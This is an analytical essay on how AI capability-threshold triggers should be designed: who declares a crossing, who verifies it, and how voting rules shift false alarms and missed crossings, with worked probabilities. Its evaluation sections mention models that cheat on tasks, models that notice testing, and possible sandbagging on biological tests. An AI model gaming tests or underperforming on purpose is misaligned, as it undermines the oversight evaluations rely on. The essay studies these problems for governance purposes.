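# Who must agree before an AI capability threshold counts as crossed: two-key, rebuttable and any-party triggers

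## What a capability trigger is and who declares one today

Some rules for advanced AI take effect only when a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. A developer might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without help. A law might forbid a company to use a powerful model to build the next one until regulators have looked at it. Somebody has to decide from test results, which are usually messy, whether a model has passed the threshold, so the rule also needs a trigger, a procedure that turns evidence of a crossing into a declaration with consequences. Besides setting the threshold, the people designing the rule must choose who has to agree that a model has crossed it, and that choice can determine whether the rule ever takes effect.

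*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from compute thresholds and risk thresholds. A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can forecast that number before training starts, but it is a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Estimates of AI risk are far too unreliable to use this way, so the paper recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on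 the capability thresholds to make decisions.

They also call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. Defining a threshold is a different job from ruling that a particular model has crossed it, and the same body need not do both.

### The parts of a trigger

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a yardstick that makes a good running example. It concerns AI research automation, meaning AI systems doing the work of developing further AI systems, and the line is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, caused by AI. A full trigger built on that line would have six parts:

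- Threshold: the doubling, plus some statement of how long "sustained" is.
- Evidence: perhaps the developer's records of how fast its models improve, or tests of how long a research task a model can finish alone.
- Declarant: whoever says that the crossing has happened.
- Verifier: whoever checks the declarant, if the rules provide for anyone.
- Consequence: what changes on declaration, say a ban on using the model to develop its successor until safeguards improve.
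- Deadline: how long each body has to act. This needs a silence rule, which fixes what the procedure treats as decided when a body misses its deadline.

The threshold in this example depends partly on a counterfactual. It is crossed when *v*/*v*₀ ≥ 2 over some agreed stretch of time, where *v* is the developer's actual pace and *v*₀ is the pace it would have managed without AI doing any of the work. Anyone with enough access can estimate *v*, but nobody can observe *v*₀. Suppose a developer's models gain 10 points a year on some index, then 20 in a year when the developer also triples its computing power. A sceptic could attribute the faster gains to the added computing power and an enthusiast could attribute them to the AI, because the records are consistent with both explanations.

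The word "sustained" creates a separate problem, because a declarant who waits for twelve months of doubled progress lets two years' worth of development go by before acting.

### How declarations fail, and three ways to make them

A false alarm is a declaration made when no model has crossed the threshold. For example, a regulator might announce the doubling and later learn that a new data centre caused it. A missed crossing is one that nobody declares. This could happen if a model used only in-house doubles a developer's pace, but the developer's rules require tests only before a public release.

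Honest people can make both mistakes. Capture, by contrast, means that a key-holder (a body whose agreement is necessary or sufficient for a declaration) serves the interest of a party it should judge, or of that party's rivals or political masters. An example is an auditor that earns most of its fees from one developer and keeps finding reasons to say "not yet". Deadlock means that there is no valid decision either way because the needed bodies disagree or do not act. For example, the developer reports a doubling, the verifier finds the evidence too thin, and no rule covers what happens next.

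There are three basic ways to hand out the keys:

- Under a two-key rule, two bodies must both agree before the declaration takes effect; in the usual version the developer declares and another body verifies.
- A rebuttable declaration comes from the regulator and stands unless the developer shows that it is wrong.
- With an any-party trigger, any one of several named bodies can make the declaration alone.

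Two-key rules and any-party triggers are both *k*-of-*n* rules, which require at least *k* out of *n* bodies to agree. A two-key rule is 2-of-2, and an any-party trigger among three bodies is 1-of-3. Rebuttable declarations don't fit this scheme very well, because they are distinguished by the burden of proof rather than the number of votes. Rules can also mix these types, and many mixtures would rely on provisional effect, which means that consequences already apply while somebody is still checking the declaration.

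### Developers mostly judge themselves

None of the prominent declarations of 2026 used a two-key, rebuttable or any-party trigger. In most cases, a developer chose the threshold, weighed the evidence and announced whether it had been crossed. Governments have begun to write their own rules, including a US order on covered frontier models.

OpenAI grades its models under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, whose upper levels are High and Critical. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI made that decision itself, although outsiders supplied some evidence about the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

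A few days later, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. The intern is a research goal, not a level in the Preparedness Framework, so the declaration carried no consequence. OpenAI's head of global affairs was more cautious that same week in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wrote that AI agents could perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive successive generations of AI on their own, was not happening.

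On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) formally placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High for AI self-improvement and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol below that level. Both models were also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI called Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the self-improvement level, which would still be true if an internal model had met it months earlier. He gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", which is fair, though it assumes that OpenAI could have dodged.

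In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which launched in September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its own criterion, a sustained doubling, had not been met. The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, it published an R&D Automation Index, which found that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. These ratings are cheap and an outsider would struggle to replace them, but they mean that Anthropic's models helped assess their own contribution.

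An AI-led share of 26% can be consistent with "no doubling" in the speed of development. If that share of the work took no time and everything else went at its old speed, development would run 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. But the rest surely doesn't go at its old speed, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and a share of the work need not be a share of the time. The index therefore can't establish a doubling or rule one out, so someone has to judge whether one has occurred, and for now Anthropic does.

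OpenAI's "yes" does not contradict Anthropic's "no", because the companies set different thresholds and tested different models against them. An outsider can learn little from either answer about which company is further along.

Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their models' capabilities. An announcement like the intern brings prestige, while crossing a threshold under a safety policy brings restrictions. The decision can also have financial consequences. A clause in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership would have voided Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once artificial general intelligence arrived, though Willison (2026) reports that the clause appeared to end in late April. OpenAI's Lehane wrote that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks, and he asked for independent verification and mandatory national requirements.

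### Competent bodies can disagree

A measurement from June 2026 suggests that competent independent evaluators might not all reach the same answer about a model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR does not consider these figures robust.

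In working time, that is about a day and a half, nearly two weeks, or close to seven weeks. If a rule set its threshold at one working week, 40 hours, the model would exceed it on the two longer readings and fall well short on the shortest.

There are three reasonable ways to score a run in which the model cheated. An evaluator can count it as a failure, because the model did not do the task. They can count it as a worrying kind of success, because finding a route to the goal that the task's designers overlooked takes skill. Or they can exclude it, because it shows nothing about the task either way. An evaluator who mainly fears missed crossings will lean towards counting cheats as successes, and one who mainly fears false alarms will lean the other way. Their results can differ by a factor of 24 even if both are competent and independent.

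It is harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold when the model can notice that it is being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra had. thezvi connected this with the biological tests, where the high-level scores had slipped slightly, and worried about sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. He doubted that the GPT-6.2 models belonged at the Critical level for biology but was not confident that they didn't, whereas OpenAI had settled on High. A low score from a model that may be holding back is weak evidence that it has not crossed a threshold, and evaluators will disagree about how weak.

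### The November proposals for shared thresholds

If every developer has its own line and its own way of measuring, an obvious repair is a common line and a common measure. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he published some of OpenAI's internal figures as a first step. In its logarithmic form the measure is the average surprise per token, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model reads as one unit:

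log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower is better, so a model "crosses" a perplexity limit by falling below it. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities in a window of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and says that he does not know what they will be.

He proposed that developers commit not to cross "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

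Under this scheme, someone must rule that a model has reached the limit, and someone must later rule that monitoring has reached the milestone that allows development to continue. A developer in a race would want the first ruling to come late and the second to come early. Pachocki does not say who would make either ruling. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

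A good enough metric might make the verifier's job mechanical, but perplexity isn't good enough yet. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the same total surprise, but one splits it into 30% more tokens. If the first scores 0.70, the second scores 0.70/1.3 ≈ 0.54. That is far beyond Pachocki's window, so a limit that ignored tokenization would produce a false alarm even though the models are equally capable. Averaging over characters instead of tokens removes this distortion, but developers also use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, as Pachocki concedes in the list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces.

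The same list also has a weakness in the opposite direction. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but doesn't change its perplexity. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reads OpenAI's published graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all the progress between them to later stages of training and to reasoning. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed most of that progress. This is presumably why Pachocki also wants "other measurements", but once a limit rests on several measurements, somebody must weigh them against each other, which again raises the question of who decides.

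OpenAI adopted the idea as a company on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI. The post argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so that people keep control of the future. Its two main principles are that limits should move as safeguards and human capabilities improve, and that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross each capability threshold. According to Anews, the first threshold should concern whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does, with perplexity and other evaluations as the common benchmark.

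The post does not say who the demonstration is for. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes, drawing on The Next Web, that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories respect it, or what would happen if one did not. Citing The Brief, the outlet adds that third parties cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they come from the company's internal code. In terms of the six parts, OpenAI offered a kind of evidence and a rough idea of the threshold, but did not specify the verifier or the consequence. That gap is serious by OpenAI's own reasoning. The company, which paused training of its most capable models in September, argues that without shared standards a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same.

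Anthropic's chief executive published a rival plan on the same day that gives government a definite role. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Regulators could block training or deployment that posed an unacceptable risk. A qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

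An agency with those powers could plausibly also rule on whether a given model had crossed a threshold, but the power to set thresholds and extend waits does not by itself include the power to make that ruling. The wait of 60 to 90 days, for instance, applies only once someone has found a model "much more capable" than the last. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi similarly asked who would audit the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require, and who would decide whether they are good enough. He saw a partial answer in Amodei's embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, but noted that the laboratories, which have intellectual property to protect, have so far given such evaluators less than the full access they promised.

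## How the rule for combining verdicts sets false alarms and missed crossings

Suppose a law names several bodies to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Each reviews the evidence and answers yes or no, and the law needs a rule for combining their verdicts into one. With the same reviewers doing the same work, the choice of rule can move the chance of a false alarm from one in 400 to one in seven.

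### Counting the verdicts

Assume for now that the *n* bodies make their mistakes independently. Each says yes with probability *p*, which is its detection rate *d* if the model has crossed the threshold and its false-alarm rate *f* if it hasn't.

Pick any particular group of *j* bodies. The chance that exactly these say yes while the rest say no is *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), and there are C(*n*, *j*) ways to pick a group of that size. A *k*-of-*n* rule produces a declaration whenever at least *k* bodies say yes, so we add up the cases:

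P(declaration) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

Replacing *p* with *d* in the formula gives the rule's detection rate, and replacing it with *f* gives its false-alarm rate. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula for committees that vote on investment projects.

For a two-key rule, the sum has one term, *p*². For an any-party trigger, it is quicker to subtract the chance that everybody says no from one, which gives 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

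Now suppose, for illustration, that each body detects a true crossing 80% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews. For the last column of the table, suppose also that the bodies review a developer every quarter for three years and that no model crosses the threshold in that time.

| Rule | Chance of a declaration | Detects a true crossing | False alarm in one review | At least one false alarm in 12 reviews |
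|---|---|---|---|---|
| One body alone | *p* | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| Two-key (2-of-2) | *p*² | 64% | 0.25% | 3% |
| 2-of-3 | 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 89.6% | 0.73% | 8% |
| Any-party (1-of-3) | 1 − (1 − *p*)³ | 99.2% | 14.3% | 84% |

The two-key rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses 36% of crossings, compared with 20% for a single body. The any-party trigger misses fewer than 1% of crossings, but it will very probably raise at least one false alarm over three years with no crossing, and it averages 1.7 in that time. The 2-of-3 rule is the only one of the three that beats a single body on both counts.

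The last column is calculated as 1 − (1 − *A*)^12, where *A* is the rule's false-alarm rate in one review. This assumes that false alarms in different quarters are independent. In practice, a quirk of one test might cause a false alarm, and the bodies would then either repeat the error every quarter or find the quirk and stop making it. Repeated reviews also give the bodies more chances to catch a crossing they missed, though they would catch it late.

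### What the errors cost

To choose between the rules, we need to know how bad each error is. Let *M* be the cost of a missed crossing, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and π the chance, before anybody has looked, that the model has crossed. If a rule has detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *A*, then its expected cost per review is

π(1 − *D*)*M* + (1 − π)*A* *F*

Take π = 10% and write *c* for *M*/*F*, the number of false alarms that would be as bad as one miss. Measured in units of *F*, the expected costs are:

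- Two-key: 0.036*c* + 0.00225
- 2-of-3: 0.0104*c* + 0.00653
- 1-of-3: 0.0008*c* + 0.128

The 2-of-3 rule gives the lowest loss of these rules when *c* is between about 0.17 and 12.7. The two-key rule is best below that range, and the any-party trigger is best above it.

A lone yes among three reviews should lower the estimated chance of a crossing from 10% to about 7%. It turns up 9.6% of the time when the model has crossed and 13.5% of the time when it hasn't, because a real crossing would usually convince at least two of the bodies. Declaring a crossing on a lone yes therefore makes sense only if a miss is at least 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who thinks it ten times as bad should still ignore a lone yes. Two yeses out of three raise the chance from 10% to 86%.

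By the same arithmetic, 97% of declarations would be correct under the two-key rule, 93% under 2-of-3, and only 44% under the any-party trigger. A developer that had to stop work after every any-party declaration would stop unnecessarily more than half the time.

These boundaries depend heavily on the prior probability that a model has crossed the threshold. They rise to about 1.8 and 140 if one review in a hundred concerns a model that has crossed, and fall to about 0.02 and 1.4 if half do. So the case for an easy trigger gets stronger as AI systems approach the threshold, even if nobody changes their view of how bad false alarms and missed crossings are.

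It's hard to say what *c* should be for a threshold such as a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development. Someone who expects AI systems to run out of control soon after the threshold is crossed will put it in the hundreds or higher. Someone who doubts this, and who expects a pause to let a less careful rival take the lead, might put it below one. The designers also have some influence over *c*, because they choose the consequence. A false alarm that leads to a month of extra monitoring does much less harm than one that halts a training run, so a mild consequence can justify an easier trigger.

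### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked why a market economy and a bureaucracy make different mistakes, and compared two arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau approve it. In a polyarchy, two firms judge projects separately, and a project that one firm turns down can still go to the other. If we read "project" as "proposed declaration", the hierarchy is a two-key rule and the polyarchy is an any-party trigger. Rejecting a good project corresponds to missing a crossing, and accepting a bad one corresponds to a false alarm.

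With equally skilled reviewers, a polyarchy accepts more good projects than a hierarchy, and also more bad ones. Both reach the same decision when the reviewers agree, so the difference in performance comes entirely from projects with mixed reviews. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) use this to give a simple test in the discussion-paper version of *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. The polyarchy is better if the average project with one yes and one no is worth accepting, and otherwise the hierarchy is better.

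The same test applies to declarations. With two bodies like those in the table, the probability of a split verdict is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% after a true crossing and 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% otherwise. If the prior probability of a crossing is 10%, a split verdict raises it to 27%, so declaring a crossing is worthwhile if a miss does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. A government that can find only two competent bodies has to decide whether a miss is that much worse, because it can't use a 2-of-3 rule.

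The 1988 paper adds committees, where every member reviews every project and *k* can take any value. Raising *k* makes the committee accept fewer projects, both good and bad, while adding members without changing *k* makes it accept more of both. The worse the average project, the more votes the committee should require, which is the effect of the prior in the previous section. The number of votes required should also grow with the committee, but more slowly. If members are more likely to reject a good project than to accept a bad one, as the bodies in the table are, *k* should rise by less than one for every two members added.

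With five independent bodies of the same quality as the three in the table, a 2-of-5 rule would detect 99.3% of crossings and raise a false alarm in 2.3% of reviews. That is slightly more crossings than the three-body any-party trigger detects, with less than a sixth of the false alarms. Someone worried mainly about missed crossings should therefore consider recruiting more bodies before letting each of them declare a crossing alone. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same two arrangements, similarly finds that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually somewhat inefficient.

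More bodies cost more, though, and Sah and Stiglitz treat the cost of evaluation as central, because if evaluation were free, a committee could make its errors as rare as it liked by adding members. A hierarchy costs less because the second bureau reviews only what the first has approved. In the running example, a verifier who waits for the developer to declare a crossing would do a review in one quarter out of eight (10% × 80% + 90% × 5% = 12.5%), while five bodies that all look every quarter would do five full reviews each quarter. For AI, access and qualified people may well be scarcer than money, and five capable evaluators with deep access to one developer would be hard to get.

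The analysis so far assumes that reviewers' standards are fixed. Sah and Stiglitz also let each reviewer choose how strong the evidence must be for approval, and found that reviewers in a polyarchy set a higher bar than those in a hierarchy. This makes sense because a firm in a polyarchy knows that nobody will check its approval and that the other firm has already rejected some of the projects it sees. The change in standards can reverse the earlier conclusions. In an example with symmetric gains and losses, the polyarchy does better when good projects are in the minority, which is the opposite of what fixed standards imply. So a real any-party trigger might raise fewer false alarms than the 14.3% in the table, because bodies that know they can declare a crossing alone may hesitate to do so.

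### When the keys open the gate instead

So far, a yes has meant that the threshold has been crossed. Many rules instead use keys to give permission. Suppose a developer may release a model only if two bodies both certify that it has not crossed the threshold. This is also a two-key rule, but either body can block the release by refusing to certify, so for stopping dangerous models it works like an any-party trigger.

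Under an any-party trigger with the same two bodies, a model that has crossed the threshold gets through only if both miss it, which happens 0.2² = 4% of the time. The trigger therefore stops 96% of models that have crossed, compared with 64% under a two-key trigger. It also stops 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of models that have not crossed, which is 39 times the two-key trigger's 0.25%.

Permission fails when fewer than *k* of *n* bodies approve, which means at least *n* − *k* + 1 refuse. A *k*-of-*n* permission is therefore an (*n* − *k* + 1)-of-*n* alarm. The 2-of-3 rule is the same in both forms, so a government that uses it gets the same result whichever way the question is phrased, provided every body votes. Sah and Stiglitz noted the same equivalence: a polyarchy that accepts projects selects the same ones as a hierarchy that vetoes them, if coordination requires no resources. They added that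 it often does require some. A unit with a veto must notify everyone who might otherwise go ahead, while a firm that can approve a project alone doesn't need to tell anyone.

In proposals like Pachocki's, one ruling would start a restriction and another would end it. Requiring the same two bodies to agree on each ruling would make the restriction hard to start and hard to lift, while letting either body rule alone would make both easy. We know very little about how a requirement that two bodies agree would work until we know what happens when they disagree.

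### Shared evidence

The table depends mostly on the assumption that the bodies err independently. But two bodies that read the same test results from the same developer will often make the same mistake, and then the second verdict adds little to the first.

A simple model shows how much this matters. With probability *s*, the bodies all return the same verdict, which is as accurate as a single body's. Otherwise they decide independently, which makes the correlation between any two verdicts *s*. If *p* is a single body's rate and *P* is the rule's rate from the table, the rule's new rate is *s* *p* + (1 − *s*)*P*. Each cell below gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

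| Correlation | Two-key | 2-of-3 | 1-of-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% and 0.25% | 89.6% and 0.73% | 99.2% and 14.3% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% and 0.73% | 88.6% and 1.2% | 97.3% and 13.3% |
| 0.5 | 72% and 2.6% | 84.8% and 2.9% | 89.6% and 9.6% |
| 1 | 80% and 5% | 80% and 5% | 80% and 5% |

In the bottom row, every rule performs like one body. Even a small correlation weakens each rule where it was strongest. A correlation of 0.1 almost triples the two-key rule's false alarms and more than triples the any-party trigger's misses, from 0.8% to 2.7%. At 0.5, the two-key rule raises one false alarm in 38 reviews instead of one in 400. Adding members doesn't help either. Sah and Stiglitz's point that a large enough committee makes perfect decisions relies on the law of large numbers, which doesn't help when every member repeats the same verdict.

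Shared methods and data could produce this correlation. A sandbagging model could fool every evaluator that uses similar tests, so their misses would coincide. If all the bodies estimate a developer's pace from its own records and overlook the effect of a new data centre, their false alarms would coincide. And if two bodies adopted the same convention for scoring runs in which a model cheated, they would probably agree, but mostly because of the convention.

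Rules can also create the problem when they define what counts. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) looks for such blind spots. It covers incidents rather than capability thresholds, but both require someone to decide from incomplete evidence whether a case has passed a line. The paper draws on AI laws and older reporting systems in public health, banking and aviation to build a flowchart of eight criteria for when an incident calls for an international response. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the case falls within scope. The third covers events so serious that they are escalated before anyone confirms harm, such as help with making biological weapons or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The rest cover patterns across incidents, the kind and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible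 damage and near misses.

The researchers applied the chart to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked whether it would have escalated, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the details to see when the answer would change. Five incidents escalated, two produced an alert, and three led to no action. The chart worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude Code.

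The chart had more trouble with harm that accumulates. At its peak, the chatbot Grok's image generator produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and escalation on severity requires a 4. An assessor who rated the images one at a time would never escalate, and neither would a second assessor with the same instructions. The chart caught the case only because one criterion groups related incidents. Even then, the result looks a bit fragile, because Gomez and colleagues also report that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

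They found the same weakness in existing law. California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, counts the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. If somebody stole the weights but no such harm had yet resulted, two agencies applying that definition would both conclude that no reportable incident had occurred. Ten agencies would conclude the same, because they would all be following the same text.

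Reviewers can also miss the same crossing because they rely on the same data. Gomez and colleagues write that, for most types of incident, the early signs are visible almost entirely to developers, who have the least incentive to report them. In a plain-language summary, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado add that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems. A third reviewer with access to the same developers' logs would have missed those campaigns too, but could have caught them with a different source.

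This is decent evidence that shared definitions and shared data can cause every reviewer to miss the same thing, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The researchers tested their own framework on ten cases chosen to cover different kinds of risk, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some steps differently. They did not have separate teams score the same incidents, so the study gives no estimate of *s*.

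Incident rules cover discrete events, but some harms are what Gomez and colleagues call standing conditions, which have no clear start or end. A gradual speed-up in AI research is similar. For standing conditions, they propose the method banks use for fraud, which is to agree on a baseline and a tolerance and to escalate when losses exceed that tolerance. Applying this to a doubling of pace would mean agreeing in advance on how fast a developer would move without AI's help. The bodies would then not have to argue about this every quarter, but if the agreed baseline were wrong, they would all make the same mistake.

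### Voting as if the others had agreed

Even bodies with separate evidence may not vote according to what they found. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) made this point about juries that must be unanimous to convict.

When a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote affects the verdict only if the other eleven have voted to convict. A juror who wants the right verdict should therefore assume that they have and vote accordingly. Eleven votes to convict would be strong evidence of guilt, perhaps strong enough to outweigh the doubts of a juror who leans slightly towards innocence, so that juror votes to convict as well. If every juror reasons in this way, the votes no longer carry the information that made them persuasive. In a model of this behaviour, requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both convicting the innocent and acquitting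 the guilty, and the chance of convicting an innocent person can increase with the size of the jury.

How strong is this effect with two expert bodies? Take a body in the running example whose own review found no crossing. Under a two-key rule, its vote matters only if the other body says yes. Supposing that it does, the odds of a crossing are

(0.1/0.9) × (0.8/0.05) × (0.2/0.95) ≈ 0.37

where the three factors are the prior, the other body's yes and this body's own no. That is a 27% chance. If three bodies had to agree, the same reasoning would start from two yeses and reach 86%. The pull towards yes is therefore a good deal weaker with two bodies than with three, let alone twelve.

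A body that considers a miss more than about 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm would still prefer to say yes at a 27% probability of a crossing, even though its own finding was negative. If both bodies considered a miss ten times as bad, then in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each would say yes after about 15% of its negative findings, and the pair's false-alarm rate would rise from 0.25% to 3.8%. In another equilibrium, one body always says yes and leaves the decision to the other. The pair then has the same 5% false-alarm rate as a single body, so the second key no longer reduces false alarms.

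The figure of 2.7 is also the point at which, under Sah and Stiglitz's test, a split verdict justifies a declaration. A body that shares the designers' values will therefore start to override its own findings only once the designers should have chosen an easier trigger, and its overrides partly correct their mistake. But a body that weighs the errors differently can weaken the rule. If the designers wanted two keys because they especially want to avoid false alarms, and then gave one to a body that thinks misses are ten times worse than false alarms, they won't get the protection in the table.

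Sah and Stiglitz had considered strategic reviewers ten years earlier and shown that, under certain conditions, each reviewer does best to follow its own evidence whatever the others do. But they compared following the evidence only with voting against it, not with voting yes regardless of it, which is the strategy that causes the trouble for juries.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested the jury argument on groups of three or six people, and the results supported only part of it. The groups made a decision like a jury's, under either majority rule or unanimity. Under unanimity, a large fraction of people voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the theory, the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

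Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that the model leaves out two features of real trials. A jury that fails to agree usually leads to a mistrial rather than an acquittal, and jurors can talk to each other. When he added either feature to the model, he found general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly, and unanimity then performs well again.

Both features have counterparts in a capability review. Two bodies that disagree this quarter will probably look again next quarter, so a no isn't final and they have less reason to say yes as a precaution. They can also exchange test results and written reasons, which convey much more than a vote. Unlike a juror, an agency that declared a crossing against its own findings would have to explain why in a report that the developer's lawyers would read closely.

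In the usual two-key design, though, the verifier reviews a case because the developer has already declared a crossing, so it doesn't have to imagine that the other body has agreed. The temptation to go along remains, and some deference is rational because the declaration is evidence. The same 27% applies if the verifier's own tests find nothing.

Letting the bodies talk helps with strategic voting, but it can also bring back the problem of shared evidence. If they confer before doing their own tests, they may settle on one set of evidence and one interpretation of it. If they test separately and record their findings before comparing notes, they keep most of the benefit of having two reviews, and anyone reading the file can see whether a body's vote departed from its finding. They might not use the opportunity to talk, however. Feddersen, interviewed by Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote*,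 suspected that unanimity encourages discussion less than people had assumed.

With an any-party trigger, the same reasoning favours silence. A body's yes makes a difference only if all the others have said no, and in the three-body example the chance of a crossing is then only 7%. A body that reasons this way would keep quiet unless it considered a miss more than 12.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Such restraint would reduce the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for the most alarmed of several bodies to decide for all of them. But it works only if each body correctly assumes that the others have looked and found nothing. If they haven't looked yet, its silence could leave a real crossing undeclared.

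## The developer declares and another body verifies

The usual two-key rule gives the first key to the developer, because the developer sees the evidence first. If a company uses a model only in-house, others may never see any evidence. The second key goes to a body that has no stake in the answer. With the same two bodies and the same tests, the rule can work well or very badly, depending on whether a declaration would help or hurt the developer.

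### From measurement to effect

A law could use Anthropic's measure, a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development, and bar a developer from using the model that caused the doubling to build its successor until safeguards improve. Five things would have to happen before the ban worked.

The developer has to measure its pace, and if it does so once a quarter, a crossing early in the quarter can go unnoticed for almost three months. A developer that would rather not know can put off measuring unless the law sets a schedule. An honest mistake is just as hard to correct, because the verifier never hears of a crossing that the developer's tests missed.

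The developer must then declare any result that meets the threshold. The law should specify which result obliges which officer to declare, to whom and by when. Otherwise a developer can stall by rerunning the tests until it gets a result it likes. If it stays silent, the verifier has nothing to verify, and outsiders can't distinguish the silence from a quarter in which no result met the threshold. A mistaken declaration does less damage at this stage, because the verifier can still catch it.

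Next, the developer hands over its evidence. For a doubling, this has to include records of computing power. The developer might provide the records late, or provide only a summary that leaves out unfavorable details. If the records contain an error, the verifier will probably repeat it.

The verifier then reruns the tests, or at least checks the reasoning. A developer can delay the case by answering the verifier's questions slowly or not at all. It might also try to withdraw its declaration, either because it has found a real error or because it has realized how much the ban would cost. The verifier can't easily tell which, so the law should let the verifier finish the case even if the developer withdraws.

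Finally, the ban takes effect. If it starts only when the verifier agrees, the developer gains from every delay in the previous two steps. If it starts at the declaration, the developer loses use of the model even when the alarm is false, so it will hesitate more before declaring. Somebody also has to check that the developer has stopped using the model, which is an ordinary compliance audit and much easier than deciding whether the pace has doubled.

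### The Microsoft–OpenAI AGI clause

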